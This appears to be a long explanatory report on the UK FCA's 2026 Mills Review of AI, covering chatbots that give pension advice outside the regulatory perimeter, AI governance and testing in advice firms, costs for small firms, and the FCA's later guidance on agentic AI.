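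A targeted support service cannot tell a customer whether to combine pension pots. The FCA banned such suggestions because the right answer depends on the features of each pot and the person's preferences, which are too individual for a customer segment to capture. Of the 68 respondents who commented on the ban, 36 agreed and 27 disagreed. Some thought pensions dashboards might eventually make such suggestions workable.

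Her provider can still give her general guidance on what to check, including charges and guarantees, as long as it doesn't hint that she should combine her pots. That might be enough to prompt her to look for the old paperwork. If the provider broke the rule and suggested combining them, she could complain to the Ombudsman, and the FSCS covers targeted support as well. A complaint about general guidance would be harder to win because the provider wouldn't have recommended anything.

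**A chatbot** can simply tell her to combine them. A good one would probably ask about guarantees first, but in the FCA's view, none of its rules require that. She could not take a complaint to the Ombudsman or the FSCS, which most people in Yonder's survey did not realise. Mills says consumer protection law may sometimes help, but he cites a 2025 Law Commission paper that found the law's effectiveness could depend on context. She would probably have to pursue the AI company herself.

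| | Regulated adviser | Targeted support | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it recommend combining pensions? | Yes, if suitable for her | No, but the provider can explain what to check | Yes |
| Main FCA rules | Individual suitability, Consumer Duty | Targeted support rules, Consumer Duty | None, on the FCA's view |
| Ombudsman | Yes | Yes | No |
| FSCS if the firm fails | Yes, for eligible claims | Yes, for eligible claims | No |
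| Usual cost to her | £1,000 to £3,000 | Free | Free or a subscription |

Oddly, her provider has to avoid the question even though it holds the records of at least one of her pensions, while a chatbot that has seen neither policy is free to answer it. The FCA could deal with this by restricting the chatbot or by letting the provider say more. Mills leaves the second option open, suggesting that if AI becomes more capable and less prone to error, the FCA could rethink targeted support so that firms can use AI to give more individual help.

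The FCA's view that the chatbot is not giving regulated advice is also open to challenge. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors wrote that the view "deserves serious scrutiny", though he acknowledged "genuine legal complications".

The handbook's test for advice gives his doubts some support, because "move your old pension into your new one" sounds a lot like a recommendation about two particular pensions. It is less clear whether OpenAI gives pension advice by way of business, because the same subscription also pays for help with recipes and homework. If a court decided that it did, ChatGPT would already be inside the perimeter, so the government would not need to extend it.

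### PIMFA and the Investment Association

Maria Fritzsche, senior policy adviser at PIMFA, said Mills was right to recognise the need to consider how the regulatory perimeter should evolve. She wanted the outcome to support consumer confidence "while maintaining a level playing field for regulated firms", according to International Adviser. She also said consumers need to know that AI-driven decisions are transparent, explainable and properly overseen.

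PIMFA's members bear regulatory costs that chatbot providers don't, so their complaint is fair. But a level playing field could mean stricter rules for chatbots or looser ones for advisers, and Fritzsche didn't say which she wanted. Stricter rules for chatbots would protect the saver with two pensions much better than looser rules for advisers would. TheCityUK had asked for some of each, calling for "same service, same regulation" and less cumbersome disclosure.

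The Investment Association represents 250 investment managers, which together look after £10 trillion. In its *IA comment on The Mills Review* (2026), John Allan, who runs the association's innovation work, welcomed Mills's attention to AI systems whose functions "look and feel like advice or intermediation". He offered to help the FCA turn the proposals into "practical expectations and tools".

Allan's most specific point was that the rules on disclosure and fairness need to work throughout AI-driven journeys as well as on firms' web pages. For example, a chatbot may summarise a fund manager's web page and leave out the prominent risk warning, so the investor never sees it even though the manager has followed the rules.

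Allan didn't say who should be responsible for fixing this. Investment managers presumably don't want the responsibility, since they don't control what a chatbot does with their pages. They also have less reason than advisers to want chatbots restricted, because a chatbot that recommends funds could bring them customers.

The CFA Institute wanted the FCA to judge services by their effect on consumers. Its *Response to UK FCA Mills Review* argued that the regulatory perimeter should "follow function, not technological form". On that test, the FCA might well end up regulating a chatbot that falls outside the current rules.

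### No crackdown, but plenty of work

Jonathan Herbst, global head of financial services at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, said Mills was "not proposing an immediate crackdown on Big Tech". He thought Mills was asking whether the rules need to change to reflect how people now get financial services. He expected the question to become more pressing.

Herbst raised that question in International Adviser and more directly on his firm's blog, without committing to an answer in either. In International Adviser, he asked how existing frameworks should adapt if consumers come to rely on a few large technology companies. In Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), he asked whether it still makes sense for those companies' services "to sit largely outside the traditional regulatory perimeter".

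His colleague Matthew Gregory expected "a substantial new phase of work" from the FCA that could significantly affect retail finance in the months and years ahead. He said the perimeter and operational resilience would come under strain sooner than the Consumer Duty or the Senior Managers Regime, which matches Mills's own ratings. He also told firms to adapt their governance now, because their customers and competitors will use AI whatever the firms themselves decide.

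Herbst's description is accurate. Gregory's forecast was reasonable, but it depended on the FCA's Board adopting recommendations it was free to ignore. A law firm also has an interest in telling clients to expect a lot of regulatory work. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* reports that by October the FCA was incorporating six of the recommendations into existing work, which sounds like a smaller change than a new phase.

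### How much had changed?

Omar Salem, a financial regulation partner at the law firm Fox Williams, wrote in *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution* (2026) that the review "goes much further than 'no new AI regulation'" and marks a significant shift in tone. He said the FCA had previously left City firms to work out for themselves how its handbook applied to a new technology. He had made that criticism in an earlier column, so he had some reason to see the review as a vindication.

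He wasn't alone. Capco's Charlotte Byrne also saw a change, in *Mills Review marks an ‘important shift’ in the FCA’s thinking on AI* (2026).

Other lawyers stressed how little had changed. Slaughter and May said there would be "no new bespoke AI rulebook". Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) noted that Mills recommends neither AI-specific regulation nor an immediate expansion of the perimeter. CMS said he had confirmed that the UK system doesn't need "a raft of AI-specific regulations", but warned that the FCA might expect more of firms' governance even if the rules stayed the same. A&O Shearman also expected a more "hands on" FCA.

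The second group is right about pension providers and wealth managers that are already authorised. Mills calls the framework sound, writes in his foreword that AI's progress does not mean anyone "should rush to write rules", and leaves the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime as they are. He offers these firms more clarity about rules they already have to follow.

Salem has a better case on companies that are not authorised. In January, Mills thought it premature to recommend major changes to regulation or law. In July, he recommended that the FCA examine whether the perimeter should move and consider asking for powers that could apply directly to technology companies. He also warned of a "potential regulatory framework mismatch" if AI platforms become the main way into financial services. That is a real change in six months, and it is hard to reconcile with his statement that the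 framework "remains fit for purpose".

Salem wrongly wrote that the FCA had "finally accepted" the need to act. An outgoing official had accepted it, but the Board had not yet taken the official's advice.

### Arguments against bringing chatbots inside the perimeter

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be among the companies most affected by a wider perimeter, but International Adviser's collection of reactions included none of them. OpenAI and Google had publicly disputed Which?'s tests of their chatbots, but that dispute was about accuracy rather than regulation. Much of the case against regulating these companies therefore has to come from others, including Mills.

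Mills himself gives the best argument against regulating general-purpose AI tools. He says they could give highly personalised help to people who can't get traditional advice, which could be good for financial inclusion. According to Yonder, around 5 million adults use AI to suggest what they should do about their finances. If authorisation were expensive or risky enough, an AI company might make its chatbot refuse such questions from UK users, and those users would lose free help.

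Few of them would go to an adviser instead. The FCA says many people without advice turn to family, friends or social media, and in its 2024 survey, 45% of investors aged 18 to 34 had used social media to research investing. A chatbot that gets most pension questions right may well be better than a stranger's video. This argument is much weaker for a question like the saver's, where one bad answer could cost her £600 a year for life.

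Cost is a less convincing objection, at least for the biggest companies. Firms that offer targeted support and come under the FCA's capital rules must hold at least £500,000, and a few respondents told the FCA that this could exclude some firms. A similar requirement would have little effect on OpenAI, but it might force a start-up that had built a budgeting assistant on OpenAI's model to close. A wider regulatory perimeter could therefore leave the largest AI companies with fewer competitors.

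The hardest problem is defining when a chatbot's replies become advice. If a saver asks what a guaranteed annuity rate is, the chatbot gives her information. If she then describes her two pensions and asks what people usually consider before combining them, the answer is still guidance. But if she then asks "so what would you do?", almost any useful reply is advice.

A human adviser knows before a meeting what service the client is paying for. An AI company would have to detect when each of millions of conversations moved from one category of service to another. If its system were too cautious, the chatbot would refuse to explain an annuity, but if it were too permissive, the company would commit a criminal offence by giving regulated advice without authorisation. Mills recognises part of this problem, saying that tests designed for distinct roles may work less well in continuous conversations.

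A wider perimeter would also miss some users. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, and there may then be no service provider for the FCA to authorise.

These are good reasons not to demand full authorisation of every chatbot that discusses pensions, but they are much less persuasive when an AI company takes money from the firms it recommends. If a pension provider paid a chatbot's owner £50 for each customer who transferred a pot, the owner would profit if the chatbot told the saver to combine her pensions. The owner's business would then look a lot like a broker's.

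Mills says he has not seen technology companies trying to make financial services a core business, but he expects referral deals and paid placement to develop, and worries that they could become established before regulators adapt. The FCA could start by regulating paid recommendations, because it is far easier to establish whether a company was paid than whether a sentence in a chat was advice. Rules limited to paid recommendations would also not affect most of the free help.

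## Chris Davies and the case for matching innovation with governance

Firms that already have FCA authorisation face the different problem of how to control the AI they use. A week after the review came out, Chris Davies argued for stronger controls in *The Mills Review: AI innovation must be matched by AI governance* (2026), an article for Professional Adviser. He had attended the launch, where he took the message to be that AI is "no longer simply an efficiency tool". He argued that as AI becomes embedded in financial services, firms can no longer treat governance as an afterthought.

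Chris Davies is the founder and chief executive of Model Office, according to a Professional Adviser speaker profile. He is not Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, who doubted that chatbots would close the advice gap. Model Office sells compliance technology to advice firms, including software that uses generative AI to review client files and audit compliance documents, as Baxter reported in *Model Office launches AI compliance audit software for advice firms*. The company could therefore gain customers if advisers agree with the article.

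Davies thought the review was right to move past whether firms should adopt AI and ask how to accelerate innovation while keeping consumers' trust, market integrity and effective supervision. In his foreword, Mills also says the question is no longer whether to allow AI, but he then asks "who is AI going to serve?" Davies takes faster innovation as the aim and governance as the condition, whereas a firm that started from Mills's question might decide that some uses of AI aren't worth having.

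Others made much the same case as Davies. Tamara Raoufi of the law firm TLT said accountability must be built in from the start. Sicsic, who runs an advisory firm, told insurers in *Mills Review means AI governance is now a boardroom issue* that firms able to govern more autonomous AI would gain a competitive advantage. In *The Mills Review and the governance response*, the professional services firm S&W, which has its own governance framework to promote, called governance a key practical constraint on safe adoption.

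### The review's own version

Mills makes the argument in his third recommendation, on the move to more autonomous AI. He starts from the position that accountability stays with firms and their managers. They can't pass the blame to an AI system, because it has no legal personality and nobody can sue or prosecute it.

He then turns to model risk management, a firm's process for testing, monitoring and correcting the models it relies on. Traditionally, a firm validates a model before launch and checks it again at intervals. That works for a pension projection spreadsheet, which gives the same answer in June as in January unless someone edits it. It works less well for a language model that its supplier keeps updating. The right answers can also change, so a model that handled pension tax well in October could give wrong answers after a November Budget even if nobody has changed it.

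Mills therefore wants firms to monitor AI systems while they are in use, looking for gradual loss of accuracy and unusual results. He also wants them to show how they deliver good outcomes, how their controls work and what they do when a system goes outside its limits. In *Mills Review: enhancing AI governance in financial services*, the accountancy firm Grant Thornton suggests boards ask how their firm knows its AI is working as intended and how it will know when it isn't.

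The recommendation doesn't set a testing frequency or an error limit. Mills says the FCA's expectations should be proportionate to a system's autonomy and risk. Freshfields describes how that might work, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger human control over high-value actions.

A sensible first step is to list every use of AI. The list should record how much each use does without a person, how badly a mistake would harm the customer, and how easily the firm could undo it. Sorting the list by autonomy alone would miss some risks. Mills points out that adding AI to an automatic loan assessment barely changes its autonomy, since no person was making the decision before. But the lender could still have replaced a formula it understood with a model it doesn't understand.

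Banks at least have formal model risk rules to build on, although Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that those rules predate the widespread use of generative AI and don't explicitly address all its risks. Smaller firms often rely on more general risk and compliance processes. Mills says these processes will also need to evolve, but leaves the details to later work by the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

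### Reasonable steps with a supplier's model

A senior manager's duty is to take reasonable steps, so a bad outcome alone doesn't prove a breach. The FCA would have to show that the manager did less than someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to do.

Mills gives a good reason for making this duty personal. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, but a manager whose own career is at risk has a stronger incentive to slow down.

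Addleshaw Goddard points out that no rule prescribes a senior manager responsibility for AI, but it is harder to settle what the responsible manager can do about a model somebody else built. Jaywing, a risk consultancy, objected that the review leaves lenders carrying the risk for technology they can't fully audit or control.

That objection is fair, but the manager can still act. Suppose two firms use the same AI tool to summarise clients' pension policies. The supplier updates the tool, and it starts leaving out guaranteed annuity rates.

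The manager at the first firm approved the tool in January after a thorough test and planned to retest it the following January. The manager at the second firm has the tool summarise the same 30 old policies every Monday and compares the results with the correct answers. Six days after the update, she sees that the summaries no longer mention the guarantees. She switches the tool off, finds the summaries it produced that week and has someone check them against the policies.

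Some of her clients may still have received bad summaries, but she has a much better case that she took reasonable steps. All she needed was a few dozen cases with the right answers and somebody to run them. She could do that without seeing inside the model or even knowing that the supplier had changed it.

Before signing the contract, she could have improved her position by asking for notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version while she tested the new one. Raoufi's point about starting early matters most here, because a small customer has little leverage over a supplier and almost none once it has signed. The manager also needs to understand roughly how the tool can fail, as the CFA Institute had suggested to Mills. Otherwise she might choose 30 policies with no guarantees in them.

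It is unclear whether the FCA would accept a weekly test of 30 policies. Respondents had asked Mills for clarity on questions of this kind. The FCA published some practice examples in October.

### A ten-person advice firm

A hypothetical firm has five advisers (one of them the managing director), two paraplanners who prepare research and reports, two administrators and an operations manager. It first uses AI to draft suitability letters, which explain to clients why a recommendation suits them. Mills places this at the operator stage, the lowest on his autonomy spectrum. A year later, the firm buys a system that reviews every client's investments each quarter and proposes changes for an adviser to approve.

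The table shows one way to govern both uses. The numbers are illustrative, not regulatory requirements.

| | Drafting suitability letters | Proposing portfolio changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | The managing director answers for the tool, and each adviser for the letters they sign | The managing director answers for the system, and each adviser for the changes they approve |
| **Tests** | 30 past cases with known answers, before launch and every month | Three months of proposals that nobody acts on, then 30 past cases every month and some deliberate errors |
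| **Records** | The draft, the final letter and the adviser's corrections | The client data used, the proposal, the adviser's decision and reasons, and the client's consent |
| **Limits** | The tool can't send letters, and the adviser checks every figure against the client's file | No pension transfers, and no change above 10% of a portfolio |
| **Stop procedure** | Any adviser can stop it, and the firm returns to its old templates | Any adviser can cut off its access, and the firm cancels pending trades and checks recent ones |

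The letters are less safe than their place on the spectrum suggests. A badly drafted letter about giving up a pension guarantee could do more damage than a small change to a portfolio. But the adviser has met the client and decided what to recommend before the tool writes anything, so she knows what the letter should say.

When the system proposes a portfolio change, the adviser sees its answer before forming her own. If she sees only the proposed trade and an "approve" button, she can do little except trust it. To disagree sensibly, she also needs the client's file, a note of what has changed since the last review and enough time to read both.

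### When the reviewer approves everything

Say the system proposes 200 changes a quarter, 40 for each adviser, and 3% of them are wrong. In the first quarter, the advisers spend ten minutes on each proposal and catch all six mistakes, but they spend most of that time confirming that the system was right. By the fourth quarter, they spend 30 seconds on each proposal and approve all 200.

One of the six bad proposals is for a client with £200,000 who plans to retire next spring. She told an administrator by phone that she would need £60,000 in cash, but the note never reached the system. The proposal is to move £20,000 of her cash into shares, and it comes with a well-written explanation about long-term growth. Her adviser approves it. Unless the firm has discretion to manage her investments, she has to agree too, and she probably will because her adviser has recommended it. In that case, two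 people will have approved the change without anyone checking it. If shares fall by 20% before she retires, she will lose £4,000 of the money she needed.

The firm's records would look excellent because they would show that a qualified adviser approved every change and that the client consented. Jaywing identifies a related problem at the higher levels of autonomy, where the AI system that makes the decisions also produces the evidence that they were fair. Somebody auditing this client's file would find a sensible explanation for the trade, written by the system that made the mistake. An AI audit tool like the one Model Office sells might not catch the mistake either, so the firm would have to test that tool too.

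The managing director can't spot the problem from approval rates alone. If each proposal has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that an adviser's 40 proposals are all correct is:

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

So a careful adviser would have good reason to approve all 40 about three times in ten.

Planting errors works better. The operations manager could slip five bad proposals into each adviser's list every quarter and make sure none goes any further. An adviser who approves everything would miss all five. One who catches only half of all errors would have about a 3% chance of finding all five (0.5⁵), so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence that the adviser is paying attention. The planted errors need to resemble the system's real mistakes, because catching an obvious one, such as a proposal to put a pensioner's entire savings into one company, proves very little.

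### What controls firms have

The best recent evidence on firms' controls is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part and 105 of them completed the full version.

Of those 105 firms, 94% had a firmwide AI policy, set of principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leakage. So at least four in ten had a policy but did not report ongoing monitoring. This strongly supports Davies, because writing a policy is much easier than checking whether a system still works.

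Firms' reliance on outside suppliers makes the gap more worrying. DIGIT reports that these suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Mistakes in these systems would harm a firm most, yet someone outside the firm can change them. About a third of respondents said that not being able to see enough of how external systems work was holding back their use.

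But firms have also been cautious about what they let AI do. Although 80% had deployed AI agents, only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Productivity and coding agents were the most common, and 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications. No more than 9% expected to use them within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Most of these firms still used agents mainly to improve efficiency, so Davies's opening claim is better as a forecast than as a description of 2026. Keeping AI away from customers' money is also a form of governance, and is probably more reliable than a policy document.

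The survey has limits. The regulators presented it as evidence about the firms that took part, and firms that answer a long questionnaire about AI may be better organised than those that don't. A firm that uses AI only to summarise meetings may also have little need for constant monitoring. Research by Zango, covered in Financial Reporter's *Lack of AI governance leaves financial services vulnerable, senior leaders warn*, reached a harsher conclusion. Senior people in finance told Zango that the sector was deploying AI faster than it could be governed. These are opinions, and Zango sells AI compliance software, so its research deserves less weight than the regulators' figures.

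There is much less evidence on whether human review works. DIGIT reports that 22% of firms had agents that need human approval for certain actions, but not how often reviewers catch mistakes. In his chapter on firms, Mills gives no error rates for human review either. Firms are relying on human approval as their main safeguard for more autonomous AI without much public evidence of how well it works. The FCA could ask firms for the results of planted-error tests instead of asking whether a person reviews the output.

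### The cost for small firms

The strongest objection to Davies's argument is that governance costs fall hardest on small firms. Mills accepts that they may face higher relative costs for governance, testing, assurance and managing suppliers, even if AI tools get cheaper. Much of this work doesn't depend on how many clients a firm has. Checking 30 test cases, for example, takes the same time whether the tool serves 500 clients or 50,000.

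Using the tool for suitability letters is still clearly worthwhile for the ten-person firm. If each case takes ten minutes to check, monthly testing takes 60 hours a year. If the tool saves an hour on each of 300 letters, after allowing for the adviser's check, the firm saves 240 hours a year overall.

The portfolio system is much less worthwhile. Suppose an adviser would need 15 minutes to work out each change herself and 10 minutes to check the system's proposal properly. The next table compares the firm with one that handles 100 times as many proposals and does ten times as much testing.

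| Hours a year | Ten-person firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the changes by hand | 200 | 20,000 |
| Checking the system's proposals | 133 | 13,333 |
| Time saved before testing | 67 | 6,667 |
| Testing | 60 | 600 |
| **Time saved after testing** | **7** | **6,067** |

Testing uses up 90% of the small firm's saving and 9% of the large firm's. The small firm would save almost 200 hours if its advisers spent 30 seconds on each proposal and nobody ran the tests. Because it gains least from doing this properly, it has the most temptation to let its advisers approve everything.

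The system might still be worth buying if it spots changes that the advisers would have missed. Small firms also have some advantages, such as a managing director who sits beside four other advisers and can find out without a committee that the tool is producing bad results. Compliance software could also cut the hours, which is presumably part of Model Office's pitch.

It would make more sense for small firms to share the work of testing than to be exempt from it, since their clients lose just as much from a bad recommendation. A supplier with 500 small advice firms as customers could pay an independent tester to run the same cases after every update and send every firm the results. Each firm would still need to check that its own advisers were reading the proposals, but it wouldn't have to repeat the tests itself.

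Small firms may have less time to arrange this than the lack of new rules suggests. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* reports that the FCA indicated at the launch that it expects to move towards AI-enabled supervision. Deloitte predicts that this will bring closer scrutiny of firms' governance. Until shared testing exists, the ten-person firm would probably do better to keep the letters and leave the portfolio system alone.

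## The FCA's next steps and the responses to them, September to December 2026

### Should advisers wait for the regulator?

In the summer of 2026, small advice firms had two reasons to adopt AI slowly. Testing it cost money, and nobody knew what the FCA would expect. Andrew Goodwin, chief executive of the advice firm Truly Independent, wrote in a Professional Adviser column on 1 September 2026, *As the regulator plays catch-up, should advisers race towards AI's cutting edge?*, that the review "offers tangible evidence of the FCA playing catch-up". He joked that it brought to mind *The Late Late Show*.

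His criticism is fair for general-purpose AI tools. By April, millions of people were asking chatbots what to do with their money, and in July Mills was still suggesting that the FCA consider looking into it. The criticism is less fair for authorised firms, because they had the FCA's AI Update from 2024 and could test products with the regulator.

An adviser who adopts an AI tool before the FCA publishes its examples of good and poor practice risks making choices she can't undo. Suppose she buys a tool in early September that listens to client meetings and writes the file notes, and she sets it to delete each recording after a day. If the FCA later says that firms should be able to check such notes against the original, she can change the setting but can't get the old recordings back. She could have read the FCA's examples first by waiting seven weeks, but if the tool saves three hours a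 week, she would have given up 21 hours.

Waiting once would do little harm, but the FCA's expectations will keep changing, and an adviser who waits for them to settle may never buy any AI tools. She would do better to start early with uses that are easy to undo and hold off on the rest.

Jessica Caws and Cheryl Tham, lawyers at Birketts, also expected the FCA to ask for more over time. In *What the FCA's Mills review means for financial services* (2026), published on 7 September, they noted that the FCA "does not currently propose a standalone AI rulebook", under a headline saying that regulatory expectations will need to evolve as AI becomes more autonomous. A regulator can demand more under the same rules. For example, the Consumer Duty tells firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and firms will find it harder to call a harm unforeseeable once the FCA has published an example of it.

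### The October paper on good and poor practice

The FCA published its examples six weeks later, on 19 October. *AI in financial services* (2026), subtitled "good practice and areas for improvement", draws on the FCA's conversations with industry, its supervision of firms and the work of its AI Lab. The Lab runs two testing services. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power, data and AI tools to experiment with, and AI Live Testing lets them try a system in real conditions with the FCA's support and oversight.

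This mix of evidence is useful because each source has a different bias. Firms that volunteer to test a product with their regulator are probably more careful than average, while supervisors spend much of their time on firms that worry them. A small firm should still be wary of copying an example from a company with a large data science team.

The FCA had planned the paper before the Mills Review came out. FOW (2026), a trade publication for the derivatives industry, reported in June that the FCA intended to publish examples of good and poor practice on AI governance and controls, as it had in other areas of supervision. In an article published as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins traced the paper to the Treasury Committee's January report. The committee had set a deadline of the end of 2026, which the FCA met with ten weeks to spare.

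According to Latham & Watkins, the paper concentrates on three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The first two match the committee's request, as Freshfields summarised it in February. Operational resilience was a sensible addition, since Mills thought the resilience rules came under strain even when AI did very little.

O'Hanlon (2026) reported the next day, in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, that the FCA's warnings included one about "overreliance" on AI providers. Suppose a pension provider's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day, and the provider has cut its call centre to a capacity of 300 a day. If the supplier's model fails for three days, 2,100 questions go unanswered, and some may be from savers about to make a decision they can't reverse.

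The provider could sign up a second chatbot supplier as a backup, but that would help only if the two suppliers used different underlying models. Otherwise, the provider would be paying for two services that fail at the same time. A list of staff who can return to the phones at short notice might be a better backup.

The paper adds no rules, which the FCA makes through formal instruments, normally after a consultation. Latham & Watkins describe the paper as guidance to help firms apply the existing framework. The FCA therefore couldn't discipline a firm just for departing from an example. It would have to show that the firm had broken a rule, such as the Consumer Duty, or that a senior manager had failed to take reasonable steps.

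The examples will still matter, because a manager whose firm did something the FCA had described as poor practice would struggle to argue that she couldn't have known better. But copying a good example doesn't guarantee compliance, because the Consumer Duty is about results, and a control that works for one firm's customers may not work for another's.

### Did firms get the clarity they wanted?

Firms had asked Mills for different kinds of clarity, so no single document could have satisfied all of them. TheCityUK had reported that firms particularly needed help if they had complex supply chains or depended on unregulated technology providers, but some of its members wanted worked examples and others wanted guidance only on proven problems.

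The October paper partly satisfies both groups by giving examples from the FCA's contact with real firms. Firms got less than they wanted on supply chains. TheCityUK had asked supervisors to allow for firms' limited leverage over big suppliers, but the FCA warned about overreliance, which leaves firms to address it themselves.

The CFA Institute had asked a harder question about what evidence would show that a manager had taken reasonable steps with somebody else's model. Examples don't answer this well. If the FCA praises a firm that tests its AI every week and criticises one that never tests it, a manager who tests every quarter still doesn't know whether that is enough. A numerical standard would settle this, but it would soon be wrong for some firms, and many would treat it as a target.

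On 19 November, the FCA (2026) gave firms another source of examples by launching a platform that collects real cases of AI adoption across financial services to help them spot trends and opportunities. A compliance officer should use it differently from the October paper, because it can show what other firms are doing with AI but not whether those practices are acceptable.

### "Not a regulatory free pass"

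The pensions consultancy Broadstone commented in October, as it had at each earlier stage. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Broadstone's senior actuarial director, Cormac Bradley, called the FCA's findings a "timely reminder" that firms need clear accountability and proper controls. The headline's point adds little, since few people in the industry had disputed it.

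Insurers use AI in many functions, in both the front and back office. Bradley's more useful point was that each use brings different types of risk and needs its own controls. He thought this mattered most where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers.

He is right to include the back office, as a hypothetical example shows. An insurer receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 (2%) are fraudulent. It buys an AI tool that flags 90% of the fraudulent claims for investigation and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

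| | Claims | Flagged by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 200 | 180 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 490 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **670** |

Nearly three-quarters of the flagged claims are honest. Customers don't talk to this tool, but it makes 490 of them wait longer for their money, and a few may give up. The insurer's marketing chatbot is far more visible but may do much less harm.

The chatbot and the fraud tool also need different controls. The insurer can check a sample of the chatbot's answers and correct them. Reading the fraud tool's individual decisions would reveal little, because each flag might look reasonable. The insurer needs to measure how many flagged customers turn out to be honest, how long they wait, and whether some groups are flagged more than others. A single company-wide AI policy would probably miss this, which supports Bradley's argument. Actuaries do this kind of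 measurement, and Broadstone sells actuarial advice.

Lawyers expected tougher consequences, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. They warned that the FCA would use both supervision and enforcement against failings it had detected at more than 200 financial companies. That figure doesn't measure how serious the failings were, since a failing could be anything from an incomplete record to a chatbot that misleads thousands of savers.

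Latham & Watkins, writing on LawFuel, made the milder prediction that supervisors would scrutinise AI more closely. It advised firms to compare each of their AI uses with the FCA's examples, keep evidence of how they meet its expectations and review their approach regularly. Law firms can charge for helping with this work, but the advice is sound. The ten-person advice firm with two AI tools could do the comparison in an afternoon. It should also check the FCA's page again, since the regulator last changed it on 1 December.

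More scrutiny seems likely because the FCA has said it will automate part of its supervision. A wave of enforcement is less certain, because the FCA would need to prove breaches of rules that both firms and MPs had called hard to apply to AI. A firm could also point out that the regulator published its examples only in October.

### Rusu and the "agentic regulator"

On the day the paper came out, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech at a Bloomberg policy event, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins's two main takeaways were that the FCA was embedding Mills's recommendations into live work and that it was becoming an "agentic regulator" itself.

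Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported that the FCA plans to use AI to automate more of its supervisory work, analyse what firms do and intervene faster when it finds a possible problem. The plan is close to Mills's sixth recommendation.

Small firms may notice the biggest change. A firm with ten staff can go for years without much attention from supervisors, largely because they have limited time and large firms can harm more customers. An AI system can read a small firm's returns as easily as a bank's. That would help the FCA find bad advice sooner, but a harmless oddity in a small firm's data could also lead to a list of questions that takes the managing director a day to answer.

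Faster intervention also makes the FCA's own mistakes more harmful. If its system wrongly flags a pension provider for mishandling transfers, and the FCA stops them for a week, savers with good reasons to move their money would have to wait. For this reason, Mills had wanted a person to authorise each action, but the "agentic regulator" label does not specify how much time that person would get.

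### November's warning to companies that build AI agents

The October paper was for firms that use AI. In November the FCA turned to the companies that make AI agents for the public. It did part of this work with the other three members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, the regulators for competition, communications and data protection.

In October the four regulators published a joint statement that the law still applies to AI agents. They followed it on 16 November with an open letter, saying they wanted companies launching personal agents, such as Meta's Muse, to talk to them "early and openly", and complaining that some had not. Tom Loosemore (2026), who helped set up the Government Digital Service, described the letter in *Latest Agentic Score* as a warning to all the big technology companies. He scored it as two for the regulators and nil for the government, because ministers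 had not said how agents should deal with public services. His complaint also matters for pensions, because a saver's agent would need her State Pension forecast, which comes from the government and not from any firm the FCA supervises.

The FCA set out its expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It said firms were moving from experiments with agents to real use, and that it was already talking to companies that wanted to offer agents to UK consumers. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some of these products may need authorisation at launch, while others may later change in ways that bring them inside the regulatory perimeter.

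The second group could break the rules unintentionally by updating a product. A budgeting app that only displays a saver's spending might later add a feature that pays her bills. To the user this is an ordinary update, but the company could be carrying on a regulated activity without permission from the moment the feature goes live. The FCA said it would keep assessing products as they change and would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

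The FCA also told technology companies that calling themselves technology providers would not exempt them. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, wrote that a product crosses into regulated activity when it stops giving information and starts acting. That is a good rule of thumb for payments but too lenient for pensions, because the FCA's list of activities that may need authorisation includes financial advice as well as payment services, promotions and credit broking. An agent that recommends a particular pension could therefore need authorisation even if it never handles money.

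This is hard to reconcile with the FCA's position in March, when it said that someone who asks a general-purpose AI tool for help is not receiving regulated advice. The FCA could reply that an agent differs from a chatbot, but many products are now both. The FCA also acknowledged that the legal questions are harder when a language model relies on personalised context. If a chatbot has stored a woman's age, her two pensions and her plan to retire next year, its suggestion looks much more like a personal recommendation than the same words given to someone whose details it does not have. Fatchett, the solicitor who had challenged the FCA's view, could fairly cite this acknowledgement in support.

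The FCA asked AI providers generally for clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information and advice their models produce, backed by safeguards. The wording would matter a great deal, because most people already believe that AI can make mistakes, but it would be news to many of the people in Yonder's survey that they can't take a complaint about an AI's answer to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Neither warning would take a product outside the FCA's perimeter if it was really giving advice. The FCA doesn't supervise providers outside the perimeter, so for them this is a request.

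### What a bank should do when an agent calls

Most of the coverage for financial advisers concerned firms' own duties. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) led with a reminder that the business and its senior managers remain responsible, and quoted the FCA's concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". Advisers had been complaining for months that chatbots blurred this boundary.

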